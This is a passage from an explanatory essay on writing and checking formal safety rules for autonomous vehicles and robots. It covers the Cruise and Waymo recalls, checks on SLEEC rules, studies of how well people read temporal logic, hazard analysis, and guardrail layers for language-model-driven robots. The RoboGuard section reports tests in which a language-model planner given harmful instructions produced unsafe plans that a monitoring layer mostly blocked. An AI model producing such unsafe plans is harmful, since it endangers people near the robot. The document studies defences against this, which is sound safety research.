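*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), a separate study of German rules for dual carriageways, found gaps in the law's definitions, especially where the researchers needed predicates. They tested their formulas on recordings of real traffic and used the results to refine the predicates. Human drivers broke the formal rules to varying extents. The researchers counted violations by driver and by time, which can give different impressions because someone who follows too closely for ten minutes counts as one offender but adds ten minutes of violation.

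These violations don't necessarily show that the drivers broke the law. The researchers had yet to work out how many were false alarms, and they wanted lawyers to check their interpretation of the rules. They had also adjusted the predicates using recorded driving, so the violation rates reflect their definitions as well as the drivers' behaviour. If most drivers break a formal rule, the formula may be too strict, or it may correctly state a law that people routinely ignore.

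### A pullover that dragged a pedestrian

When an automated vehicle can't continue its trip, it should reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Usually this means stopping, preferably out of the way of traffic. In an earlier example, a robotaxi caused a crash by stopping in an oncoming car's lane. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise did harm by trying to get out of its lane.

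A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which also hit her. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, which Cruise submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the vehicle stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise later stated that the software had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact.

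Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to the company's description in NHTSA's recall record, the vehicle could pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed still, for example when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of it.

Perception was partly at fault because the software misjudged the type of impact. Cruise's account suggests that the vehicle would have stayed where it was if it had recognised a frontal collision. But the rule was also at fault for using the type of impact to decide whether the car may move. A person can end up under a car after a side impact too, so the car could drag someone even if it identified the impact correctly.

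A safer rule would make the vehicle stay still after a collision until it has confirmed that nobody is underneath or directly in front:

G (collision → (¬moving W confirmed_clear))

If the designer used *no_person_detected* instead of *confirmed_clear*, the condition would be true even if a person were lying below the sensors' view, and the car could drive off. With *confirmed_clear*, the car stays still when information is missing. But it may then block a fast road after a minor scrape while it waits for someone to check, and another vehicle may hit it. No single response is safe after every collision, so the rules have to weigh one danger against the other.

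### Waymo and the stopped school bus

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA opened an investigation after one car stopped and then drove around the front of a bus, close to students getting off.

Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which included school buses. While a car waited for a bus, the software could conclude that the car was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. As formulas, the two rules would be roughly:

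G (bus_signals → stopped)

G (impeding → F[0, 5] moving)

The five-second limit is only an example, but without some time limit the rules would not conflict. If the car only had to move eventually, it could satisfy both rules by waiting until the bus switched off its lights and then clearing the way.

The feature for priority vehicles had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. The behaviour began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as impeding a priority vehicle. A car that waits while a bus picks up children isn't holding it up, because the bus isn't trying to go anywhere.

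The wrong prediction triggered the behaviour, but the rules already had a fault. They gave clearing the way priority over staying stopped, which caused no visible problems while *impeding* was rarely true near a stopped school bus. Better predictions alone would have hidden the fault again, and wouldn't have helped if the car really had been blocking another priority vehicle, such as an ambulance behind it. Waymo therefore changed the rules so that clearing the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for the bus. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

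According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations in November, after the company had announced its changes. The district had counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, asked whether the company would comply.

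NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 that had a different cause. A Waymo car travelling towards a school bus was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

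This time the error appears to have been in the value of *bus_signals*, not in the rule. No change in priorities could have prevented the violation, because the assistant's answer meant that the rule about school buses didn't apply. The designers had added the assistant to catch perception errors, but the assistant introduced this one. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus, which suggests that doing better than human drivers is not a very demanding standard here.

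On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update therefore didn't end the problem, though it may have reduced it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, so the later incidents probably cover a much longer period. A fair comparison would need violations per encounter with a stopped school bus.

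According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. Even if that is correct, there could have been violations in that period, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket.

Later in November, Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled them to. Rivers (2026) reports eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. At the end of November, Waymo had fixed one of the two problems with software and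 was still working on a remedy for the other.

Both recalls involve exceptions to ordinary traffic rules. A police officer can hold a car at a green light or wave it through a red one. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan describes an incident in which police were slowing all the traffic on a freeway by weaving across the lanes, and a Waymo car tried to drive past them. To handle such cases, a car has to recognise the signal and rank it above the usual rules. Neither Rivers nor Hogan establishes which of these steps failed. Hogan adds that the person waving the car through a red light may not be a police officer. A rule that gives hand signals priority therefore needs a predicate for whether the person signalling has authority, which is harder to sense than a red light.

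### Checking rules that contain "unless"

One line of research finds conflicts like these in SLEEC rules before a robot is in use. SLEEC rules express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule has a trigger and a response, followed by exceptions with their own responses. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a healthcare robot that opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot instead explains why it won't, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

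| Undressed? | Highly distressed? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | opens the curtains |
| yes | no | keeps them closed and explains why |
| no | yes | opens the curtains |
| yes | yes | opens the curtains |

The order of the exceptions matters. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives priority to the last exception whose condition holds. If the designer swapped the two exceptions, the robot would keep the curtains closed for a user who was both undressed and highly distressed.

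"Unless" is hard to translate into logic. Some earlier formalisations used a reading associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which "p unless q" means p ∨ q. A rule with two exceptions could then become either p ∨ q ∨ r or (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), and *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* points out that these aren't equivalent. Let *p* be "the curtains open", *q* "the user is undressed" and *r* "the user is highly distressed". If the user is undressed but calm and the curtains stay closed, the first formula is true and the second is false. Under the second formula, the robot has therefore broken the rule by doing exactly what the rule requires. The first formula is too permissive, because it also allows the robot to open the curtains in this situation.

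The repair is to treat the rule as a chain of cases with one response for each. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives SLEEC rules a precise logical form so that standard solvers can reason about them. Other tools then look for four kinds of fault, which *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) defines:

- Conflict: no robot could always obey both of two rules.
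- Redundancy: obeying one rule always means obeying another.
- Insufficiency: the rules still allow behaviour that people have listed as undesirable.
- Over-restrictiveness: the rules forbid behaviour that people want.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that checks for all four and reports its use on rules for care robots, drones that look for tree disease, and robots that work alongside people in factories. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a conflict that the tool found in the rules for a system that monitors a patient's vital signs. One rule requires the system to continue outdoor monitoring once it has started. Another forbids outdoor monitoring after the patient switches to consent that allows only partial tracking. If the patient makes this switch during a walk, the system can't obey both rules,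 and its controller gets stuck.

Each rule makes sense on its own, and a test would reveal the conflict only if the patient changed their mind at the right moment. The tool traces the conflict to the two rules and to the values behind them, but people have to decide which should come first. If consent takes priority, the system also needs a rule for what to do when it stops monitoring someone whose health may depend on it.

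A similar check might have caught the fault in Waymo's priorities. Suppose one rule requires the car to stay stopped for a school bus and another requires it to move promptly when it is impeding a priority vehicle. A tool would report a conflict if both triggers could be true at once. An engineer might have ruled out that overlap by adding the assumption that nobody can impede a bus that has stopped to pick up children. But the software's *impeding* predicate can still be true of such a bus, and the assumption doesn't cover an ambulance waiting behind the car.

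## How can anyone tell whether a specification is right and complete?

A tool can report that two rules conflict, but someone still has to judge whether the corrected rules allow only what people want. Many researchers recommend temporal logic partly because they expect that people can read it and make that judgement. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do this.

### Judging a specification by reading it

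Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. A case consisted of a starting position and a set of STL rules for blue's plans, with three possible answers:

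- Every plan that obeys the rules wins.
- No plan can obey the rules.
- Some plan obeys the rules but loses.

Suppose the specification for a game of capture the flag requires the blue player to reach the flag within 10 steps and be home by step 20, but doesn't mention a red player standing in the way. Many plans that meet the specification go around the red player and win, but one goes straight into the red player, so meeting the specification doesn't guarantee a win. A hospital reviewing its robot's specification similarly needs to know whether any permitted behaviour could hurt a patient.

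On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random would give 33%. But in half of the cases every permitted plan won, so someone who always chose the first answer would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

Participants were right more often than not when the rules guaranteed a win, but they were wrong more often than not when the rules allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. They saw a similar bias when they reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues' 2022 study, in which people judged single traces and had more trouble recognising a violation than a match.

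Unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The length of the rules, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, made no significant difference either.

The 13 participants who knew formal methods well tended to score higher, but their scores varied widely. They were also very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong, so a hospital couldn't use an expert's confidence to decide which rules to recheck.

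Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable. They found 25, of which three cited social science research to support their approach. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

The experiment is stronger as evidence against that general claim than as a measure of how often professional reviewers make mistakes. Everyone was new to the task, and a wrong answer cost a participant less than a dollar. An engineer who has worked with one robot for years would know where its rules tend to fail. The experts normally leave this kind of search to software.

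### Practice, feedback and example traces

In a follow-up experiment reported in *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement by having them work through examples. The 55 participants played a similar game with longer rules and only two possible answers, valid or invalid. One group just studied the rules. The other two had to draw routes before answering. They could call the rules valid only after drawing three routes that obeyed them and won, and invalid only after drawing one that obeyed them and lost. For one of these groups, software rejected any route that broke the rules.

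The group that only studied the rules got 62% right, compared with 66% for those who drew routes and 67% for those who also got feedback. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, which is not a clear improvement on the 45% in the earlier study because guessing between two answers gives 50%.

Three winning routes are weak evidence that every permitted route wins. People who wrongly approved a set of rules had often drawn routes that obeyed it, so they could apply the rules correctly and still miss a losing route. One participant took a more promising approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This is closer to how a model checker works, by searching for a violation. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software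 find them. The training in their study lasted one session and few participants were experts, so longer practice might work better.

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool that chooses the examples automatically. PICK starts with several candidate formulas, which a language model can supply, and looks for traces that some candidates permit and others forbid. The user accepts or rejects each trace, and PICK drops candidates that repeatedly disagree with the user. NeuroSTAR works similarly but uses language models as the judges.

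Fifty people who were not expected to know LTL used PICK to find formulas for three sentences about coloured lights. The candidate formulas, some of them wrong, came from LTL-trained people in Greenman and colleagues' studies. PICK's users ended up with the right formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained people. The advantage was clear for only one sentence, which required a light to be on exactly once, like the rule about dispensing a single dose. The comparison also favours PICK, because its users only had to judge traces and the right formula was always among the candidates, while the trained people had to write a formula from scratch.

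A test with a control group used regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. In one problem, all four candidate expressions for recognising a valid date were wrong. Only 26% of the people who read the candidates rejected them all, compared with 66% to 70% of those who judged examples. This matters for robots because a language model may offer several versions of a safety rule that are all wrong. PICK could still miss a mistake that all the candidates share, since it mainly shows examples on which they differ.

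*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes software that starts with every formula up to a certain size instead of a short list. In the paper's example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them, and must not pick up a second object before delivering the first. When the user rejects the trace "pick up, pick up, deliver", the software discards every formula that permits it. It found the right formula after 16 labelled traces and one hint in plain words, or 20 traces without the hint.

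The software identified all 36 formulas in the tests when it compared every remaining candidate. However, the "user" was a program that knew the right formula and never mislabelled a trace, and the people in the other experiments can't be expected to be that reliable. The search also covers only formulas built from the predicates it is given. With just *pickup* and *deliver*, it could not produce a rule against delivering medicine to the wrong patient, however many traces the user labelled.

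Simpler formulas may also help. *Specification Engineering*, a report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a September 2025 research seminar, summarises an experiment in which 181 people read formulas without temporal operators. They more easily understood formulas with fewer negations and fewer operators. For example, ¬(¬near ∧ ¬docked) means the same as near ∨ docked but has three more negations. A program that rewrites formulas in this way improved comprehension in a second experiment with 57 people. The report also describes a study of students learning a specification language. Hints helped them with the task at hand only when they showed exactly where an error was, and no type of hint improved what the students remembered later.

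### Four automatic checks

Software can find some faults in a specification without information about what its author wanted. *Specification*, Rozier's 2016 paper on aerospace and other autonomous systems, describes four such checks. Here is a faulty specification for the delivery robot that each would catch.

| Check | Faulty specification | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability: can any trace satisfy all the rules? | G (moving → beeping), G (night → ¬beeping) and F (night ∧ moving) | The robot must beep whenever it moves, stay silent at night, and move at night. |
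| Vacuity: does every part of a rule make a difference? | G ((near ∧ fast) → X braking), where *fast* means above 3 m/s | The robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s, so the rule never applies. The designer meant 3 km/h. |
| Realizability: can a controller satisfy the rules whatever people do? | G (call_A → F[0, 5] at_A) and G (call_B → F[0, 5] at_B), with times in minutes | Wards A and B are six minutes apart and may call at the same moment. |
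| Coverage: do the rules deal with all of the system's behaviour? | G (near → X ¬moving) as the only rule for a robot with a motorised drawer | The drawer could open anywhere without breaking a rule. |

To check satisfiability, a model checker takes a model that allows every possible trace and searches it for a trace that satisfies the rules. Rozier recommends checking each rule, its negation and all the rules together. In the table, any two of the three rules are compatible, so only checking all three together reveals the conflict. Checking the negation catches rules that can't be broken. Suppose an engineer means to write G (call → F arrive) but types G (call → F call). Every trace satisfies the mistyped rule because F includes the present moment, so the rule's negation is unsatisfiable.

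A vacuity check tests whether changing part of a rule changes the result. If the software replaces *braking* with "false", the robot still satisfies the rule, so the requirement to brake has no effect. Finding this fault requires a model that includes the robot's top speed, but software can find some vacuous rules from the formulas alone.

The ward rules, like the rules that the parked lorry brought into conflict, pass the satisfiability check and fail only the realizability check, which takes far more computation. When a specification fails the realizability check, a tool can identify the smallest set of rules that no controller can satisfy together, here the two ward rules. Chechik and colleagues report that researchers have hardly studied whether engineers find this kind of output usable.

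Coverage has several competing definitions. Under a simple one, each variable in the model must matter to at least one rule. To check this, the software might change the model so that a robot's drawer opens in a corridor, then verify the rules again. If they all still pass, no rule covers the drawer's behavior there.

Preparing the inputs takes much more time than running the checks. In a study of an automated air traffic control system, Rozier reports over 100 person-hours to prepare the inputs and less than 10 hours of computer time for model checking. A later study of a more complex version, with many possible designs, took over 1,000 person-hours to prepare. The software then took about 135 hours to run 1,620 checks, an average of about five minutes each. Including the inputs for validation and for an analysis of how faults combine, preparation took more than 2,000 person-hours.

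These totals include building the models as well as writing the rules, and neither system was a robot. Language models can now draft a formula in seconds, so a similar project might take much less time today. Engineers would still have to find out what the rules should be, as they did in the ten hours of discussion about the dressing robot.

### A specification that passes every check

Suppose the designer responds to the coverage check by adding a rule that the drawer is open only while a nurse's badge is present and the robot is still. The specification is now

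G (near → X ¬moving) ∧ G (drawer_open → (badge ∧ ¬moving))

Suppose also that the robot, as designed, makes normal deliveries and opens the drawer for nurses. The specification then passes all four checks. The two rules are compatible, each applies in some runs, a controller can obey both, and each variable in the model affects at least one of them.

On its first day, the robot drives over a patient's oxygen tube and pulls it loose. The patient is in bed, more than a metre away, so *near* is false. The robot did not break any rule, and the verification was correct.

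A better check of the formulas could not have found this hazard. Two hospitals could use the same robot, model and rules, but have oxygen tubes trailing across the floor in one and running along the wall in the other. A program that reads only the model and the rules must give the same answer for both hospitals, although the rules are incomplete only for the one with tubes on the floor.

A coverage check could find the gap if the model included tubes, but then someone would already have thought of them. The insufficiency check for SLEEC rules has the same limit, because it compares the rules with undesirable behaviour that people have listed. Rozier treats how to tell when a set of specifications is complete as a largely open question. Nine years later, Chechik and colleagues still write that "little is understood" about what makes a specification correct or high-quality.

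### Looking for missing rules

Hazard analysis starts with the harm people want to prevent and works back to its possible causes. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. Hurley and colleagues quote her view that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors".

An STPA team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as an injured patient, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including nurses and maintenance staff as well as software. For each command in the diagram, the team considers four ways in which the command could be unsafe. For the delivery robot's "drive" command, the results might be:

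| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing when needed. | The robot stays in a fire doorway during an alarm. | Leave the doorway within 30 seconds of an alarm. |
| It causes harm when given. | The robot drives over an oxygen tube. | Never drive over a tube. |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. | The robot sets off while a nurse is reaching into the drawer. | Wait until the drawer is empty of hands and shut. |
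| It ends too soon or lasts too long. | The robot stops halfway out of a lift. | Enter or leave a lift only if there is room to finish. |

Finally, the team looks for possible causes of each of these. A laser scanner that sweeps 40 centimetres above the floor can't detect a tube, so G (tube_ahead → ¬moving) would be useless without another sensor. Hazard analysis can therefore lead the team to add predicates and equipment as well as formulas.

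Such an analysis can produce a long list, like the dressing robot's 146 original requirements, but the length of the list doesn't show how many hazards are missing. The method gives a team systematic questions, which the team answers from its knowledge of the ward. If nobody on the team has seen a tube on the floor, the second row of the table might list only collisions with people.

These questions are also easy to overrate in hindsight. The right question for Mars Polar Lander would have been whether the engines could shut down too early, but a team might have asked it and still not thought of a false signal from the unfolding legs.

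Checklists from similar systems can help with faults like that. From experience with monitoring uncrewed aircraft, Rozier describes five common kinds of rule:

- Ranges: ignore a laser altimeter above the height at which it works.
- Rates: distrust a sensor if its readings show the aircraft falling faster than gravity allows.
- Relationships: compare the readings of several altimeters.
- Sequences: check that the steps of a take-off happen in the right order.
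- Consistency: check that the flight computer and the autopilot agree on the current waypoint.

For the delivery robot, the same list might suggest comparing wheel speed with the speed measured by the laser scanner, which could reveal a slippery floor. It would be less likely to suggest a rule about oxygen tubes, because the robot's sensors and motors are working properly when it drives over one.

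Language models can also suggest requirements, but there is little evidence of how well they do it. Chechik and colleagues summarise a preliminary study in which people and AI agents worked on designs for search-and-rescue drones. The agents tended to settle details too early and lose track of context, and they produced documents that looked like specifications but couldn't be used as specifications. The study is from 2025, so newer models may do better.

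Simulation is good at revealing how known parts interact in situations that nobody worked through by hand. A simulator can also show people what a formula permits. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates examples to illustrate what a formula means. The researchers used it to correct their own formulas for driving scenarios and found it useful even for people trained in logic, though they did not test this experimentally.

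The problems that simulation reveals depend on which situations engineers run. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues reproduced Alice's stuttering in simulation only after they knew which assumption to break. A simulated hospital ward with no oxygen tubes can't show a robot snagging one, however long the simulation runs.

Trials on a real ward don't have this limit, but they may be too short to reveal rare hazards. If the robot snags a tube once in 100,000 deliveries, a trial of 1,000 deliveries has about a 1% chance of revealing it. But a fleet of 100 robots that each make 50 deliveries a day would snag a tube about every 20 days.

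Incident reports can reveal hazards that a design team missed, but often only after someone has been hurt. After one of its vehicles dragged a pedestrian, Cruise changed its rule about pulling over. A rule written after an incident can also be incomplete, which may be one reason Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company's fix.

Near misses give a hospital a chance to learn before anyone is injured. The robot's monitor can log some of them automatically, such as when a person comes within half a metre of the moving robot. But if the robot tugs an oxygen tube without pulling it loose, a log that records only *near*, *moving*, *badge* and *drawer_open* will look the same as the log of a normal delivery. The hospital will find out only if a nurse or patient notices and reports it.

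## Can systems driven by general-purpose AI models be held to such specifications?

The delivery robot has one job, so its designers can at least try to list what it might do on a ward. A robot that runs on a general-purpose AI model will attempt almost anything a person asks for in plain English. In some of these robots, a language model builds a plan from ready-made commands, such as "go to the kitchen". In others, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Nobody knows how to reduce such a model to states and steps that a model checker could search. Engineers therefore often leave the model as it is and add software that checks or changes its output before the motors move.

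### Checking a plan before the robot moves

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, a layer for robots whose plans come from a language model. A designer first writes a few safety rules in English and describes the robot's commands. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. While the robot works, RoboGuard repeats these steps:

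1. It reads the robot's current map, which lists regions, objects and people, and shows how they connect.
2. A second language model, which never sees the user's instructions, reasons about how each rule applies to the map and writes a temporal logic formula for it.
3. Software joins the formulas with "and" and turns the result into an automaton.
4. The software feeds the planned commands to the automaton one by one.
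5. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard discards the plan and falls back on the safety specification alone.

Suppose the map shows a person in region 3. The second model might write G ¬goto(region_3) from the rule about harm. Any plan that includes goto(region_3) then fails the check. Because the predicates are commands, the formula can't limit how close the robot may pass to someone on its way elsewhere. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that LTL may be the wrong language where the robot's physical motion matters.

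The formulas change as the robot explores. In one trial, the map was empty at first, so no formula restricted the robot. Once it found a person, RoboGuard added a formula that kept the robot from driving into them.

In simulation, the planner alone produced unsafe plans for 92.3% of one set of harmful instructions. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, and the robot still completed every safe task. In the hardest tests, the rate with RoboGuard was 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all the unsafe plans and allowed all ten safe tasks.

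Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the layer always returns a safe plan "as determined by the safety specifications", so they trace the remaining failures to the formulas. Sometimes the second model missed a rule or misjudged what an object could do, for example by not accounting for a hammer's use as a weapon. When they removed the model's step-by-step reasoning, the rate of unsafe plans in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The model was GPT-4o. A newer one would probably write better formulas, but the theorem would still not show that they were the right ones.

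Reasoning about rules also takes time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a design with two loops. The fast loop uses only geometry. Of the movements that avoid a collision, it picks the one closest to what the model proposed. The slow loop runs about once a second and uses language models to turn rules such as "stay away from the laptop" into formulas. A robot travelling at 1 m/s covers a metre between two runs of the slow loop, so it may already be close to a newly spotted hazard before any formula covers it.

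### Reshaping a model's choices

Some models choose one small movement at a time, so there is no written plan to check. They give each possible movement a probability and use those probabilities to pick one at random. In *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, Yüksel and Aksaray (2026) change the probabilities so that the robot also satisfies an STL formula.

Suppose a user asks a robot to find the TV remote, and its designer requires F[0, 60] charger, "reach the charger within 60 steps". The method needs a backup controller whose only purpose is to satisfy this formula. Before each step, the software calculates the path the robot would take if it made a given movement and then followed the backup controller. If that path violates the formula, the software sets the movement's probability to zero. It then scales up the other probabilities so they add up to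 one.

For example, the model might give "forward" a probability of 60%, "left" 30% and "right" 10%. If going forward would make the robot miss its deadline, the probabilities become 0%, 75% and 25%. Yüksel and Aksaray show that this is the smallest change that rules out every failing movement, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

Looking ahead matters because a single step rarely breaks a deadline. Suppose 20 steps have passed and the charger is 8 metres straight ahead. At 0.2 metres a step, the robot needs all 40 remaining steps, so the software allows only "forward". A filter that looked only one step ahead would let the robot turn away, since the deadline is still 40 steps off.

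In the main test, a simulated household robot had to find a laptop. The formula also required it to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. Yüksel and Aksaray combined three models with two backup controllers and ran each combination 200 times. The unmodified models violated the formula in every run, and the modified ones satisfied it in every run. The table shows how often the robot found the laptop.

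| Model | Unmodified | With the "funnel" backup | With the "TGPO" backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

SPOC lost the most, probably because it learned by imitating example routes and performs badly when pushed off them. The other two models had trained by trial and error.

The method satisfied the formula in every test. A theorem guarantees this result if the robot moves exactly as the software predicts and the backup controller can satisfy the formula from the starting position. The method also needs a floor plan that shows the regions in the formula, and nothing moved in the test houses except the robot. If a real robot slipped and no movement led to success any more, the software would follow the backup controller without a guarantee. Kim and colleagues list gaps in research on robot arms, including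 limited evidence for methods that shape a model's actions as it produces them.

### A finished task can hide a violation

Models that control robots are usually judged by whether they finish the task. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also used temporal logic to monitor how seven of them carried out simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks. One formula requires a stable grasp until the robot releases the object. Another forbids touching anything clean after raw food until the robot has sanitised whatever touched the food. The formulas refer to properties such as "raw" or "fragile" instead of named objects, so a single formula can cover every kind of raw meat.

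Huang and colleagues counted violations per occasion on which a rule applied. On the tabletop tasks, the models that succeeded more often also broke fewer rules. On the more complex kitchen tasks, where five models were tested, those that succeeded more often tended to break slightly more rules. When the task was to plate or serve food, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per occasion, compared with 0.06 for all runs. Checking only the finished plate would have missed these violations. However, the monitors read their predicates directly from the simulator, while a real robot would have to use its sensors to judge whether a grasp was stable.

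Homes also contain hazards that no predicate covers. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot can keep its arm well clear of the pitcher and still drag it off the table by the cord. Like the delivery robot with the oxygen tube, it breaks no rule about contact or distance.

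A model that can interpret the scene may detect the cord. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) presents CORE, which infers rules from what a robot sees and turns them into boundaries that the robot must not cross. According to Tsai and colleagues, the remaining failures in 30 trials with a four-legged robot came from misreading the situation or misplacing a boundary, and none came from failing to enforce a correct one.

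Tsai and colleagues also point out that a hazard can remain after a task ends. If someone interrupts a robot while it is rinsing paint out of a cloth and later asks it to wipe a pale chair, the cloth may still have paint on it. A formula such as G (painted → (¬wipe W checked_clean)) would forbid wiping with the painted cloth until it has been checked, provided that *checked_clean* depends on looking at the cloth and not on a task list that marks the rinsing as done.

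### Rules that stay in English

Another approach is to leave the rules in English and let a model apply them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call such a set of rules a robot constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They generated constitutions from everyday photographs. A model suggests a dangerous change to a photograph, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes it. The model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. Software merges thousands of these rules into a shorter list that people can review and edit.

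Before the robot acts, a model judges whether the instruction violates the constitution. One generated rule is to avoid actions that could cause people "harm, distress, or confusion". Such a rule covers far more than a formula about distance, but its effect depends on the model's judgement.

| Situation | G (near → X ¬moving) | "Avoid actions that could cause harm" |
|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps rolling towards a nurse. | A violation, if the robot computes *near* correctly | A violation, if the model recognises the danger |
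| The robot drives over an oxygen tube with nobody near. | No violation | A violation, if the model sees the tube and knows what it is for |
| The same data come up twice. | The same result both times | The model may judge them differently |

Sermanet and colleagues tested constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, in which a model judges whether an instruction is undesirable in a given scene. They based some of the questions on injury reports from US hospitals. With the best constitution, the model agreed with people's answers 84.3% of the time. They state that the constitutions are "not intended for deployments requiring safety guarantees".

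They also had a model look for cases where a rule gives a bad result and then amend the rule. Asimov's First Law, for instance, would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the amended law asks the robot to minimise harm. For one generated constitution, such amendments raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. But a model told to minimise harm has to compare everything it could do, because the rule no longer names an event to look for, such as an injury.

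*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which also tests whether models stay within the limits of a particular robot body, such as a gripper that is only a simple clamp. *ARC* (2026) reports that three models from 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, each broke such constraints at least 30% of the time when they had to reason about the robot's limits, physics and images together.

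Google DeepMind has since released newer robot models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when it is unsure. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only once the area is clear. This resembles the delivery robot's stopping rule, except that a learned model decides when the rule applies. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

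The two approaches can be combined. In RoboGuard, a model translates rules written in English into logic for each new map. The check is then exact, but the translation still depends on the model's judgement.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs for AI systems in general. According to bgold (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed "provably safe AI" in September 2023, and a larger group set out a broader version the following May. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call the broader version guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

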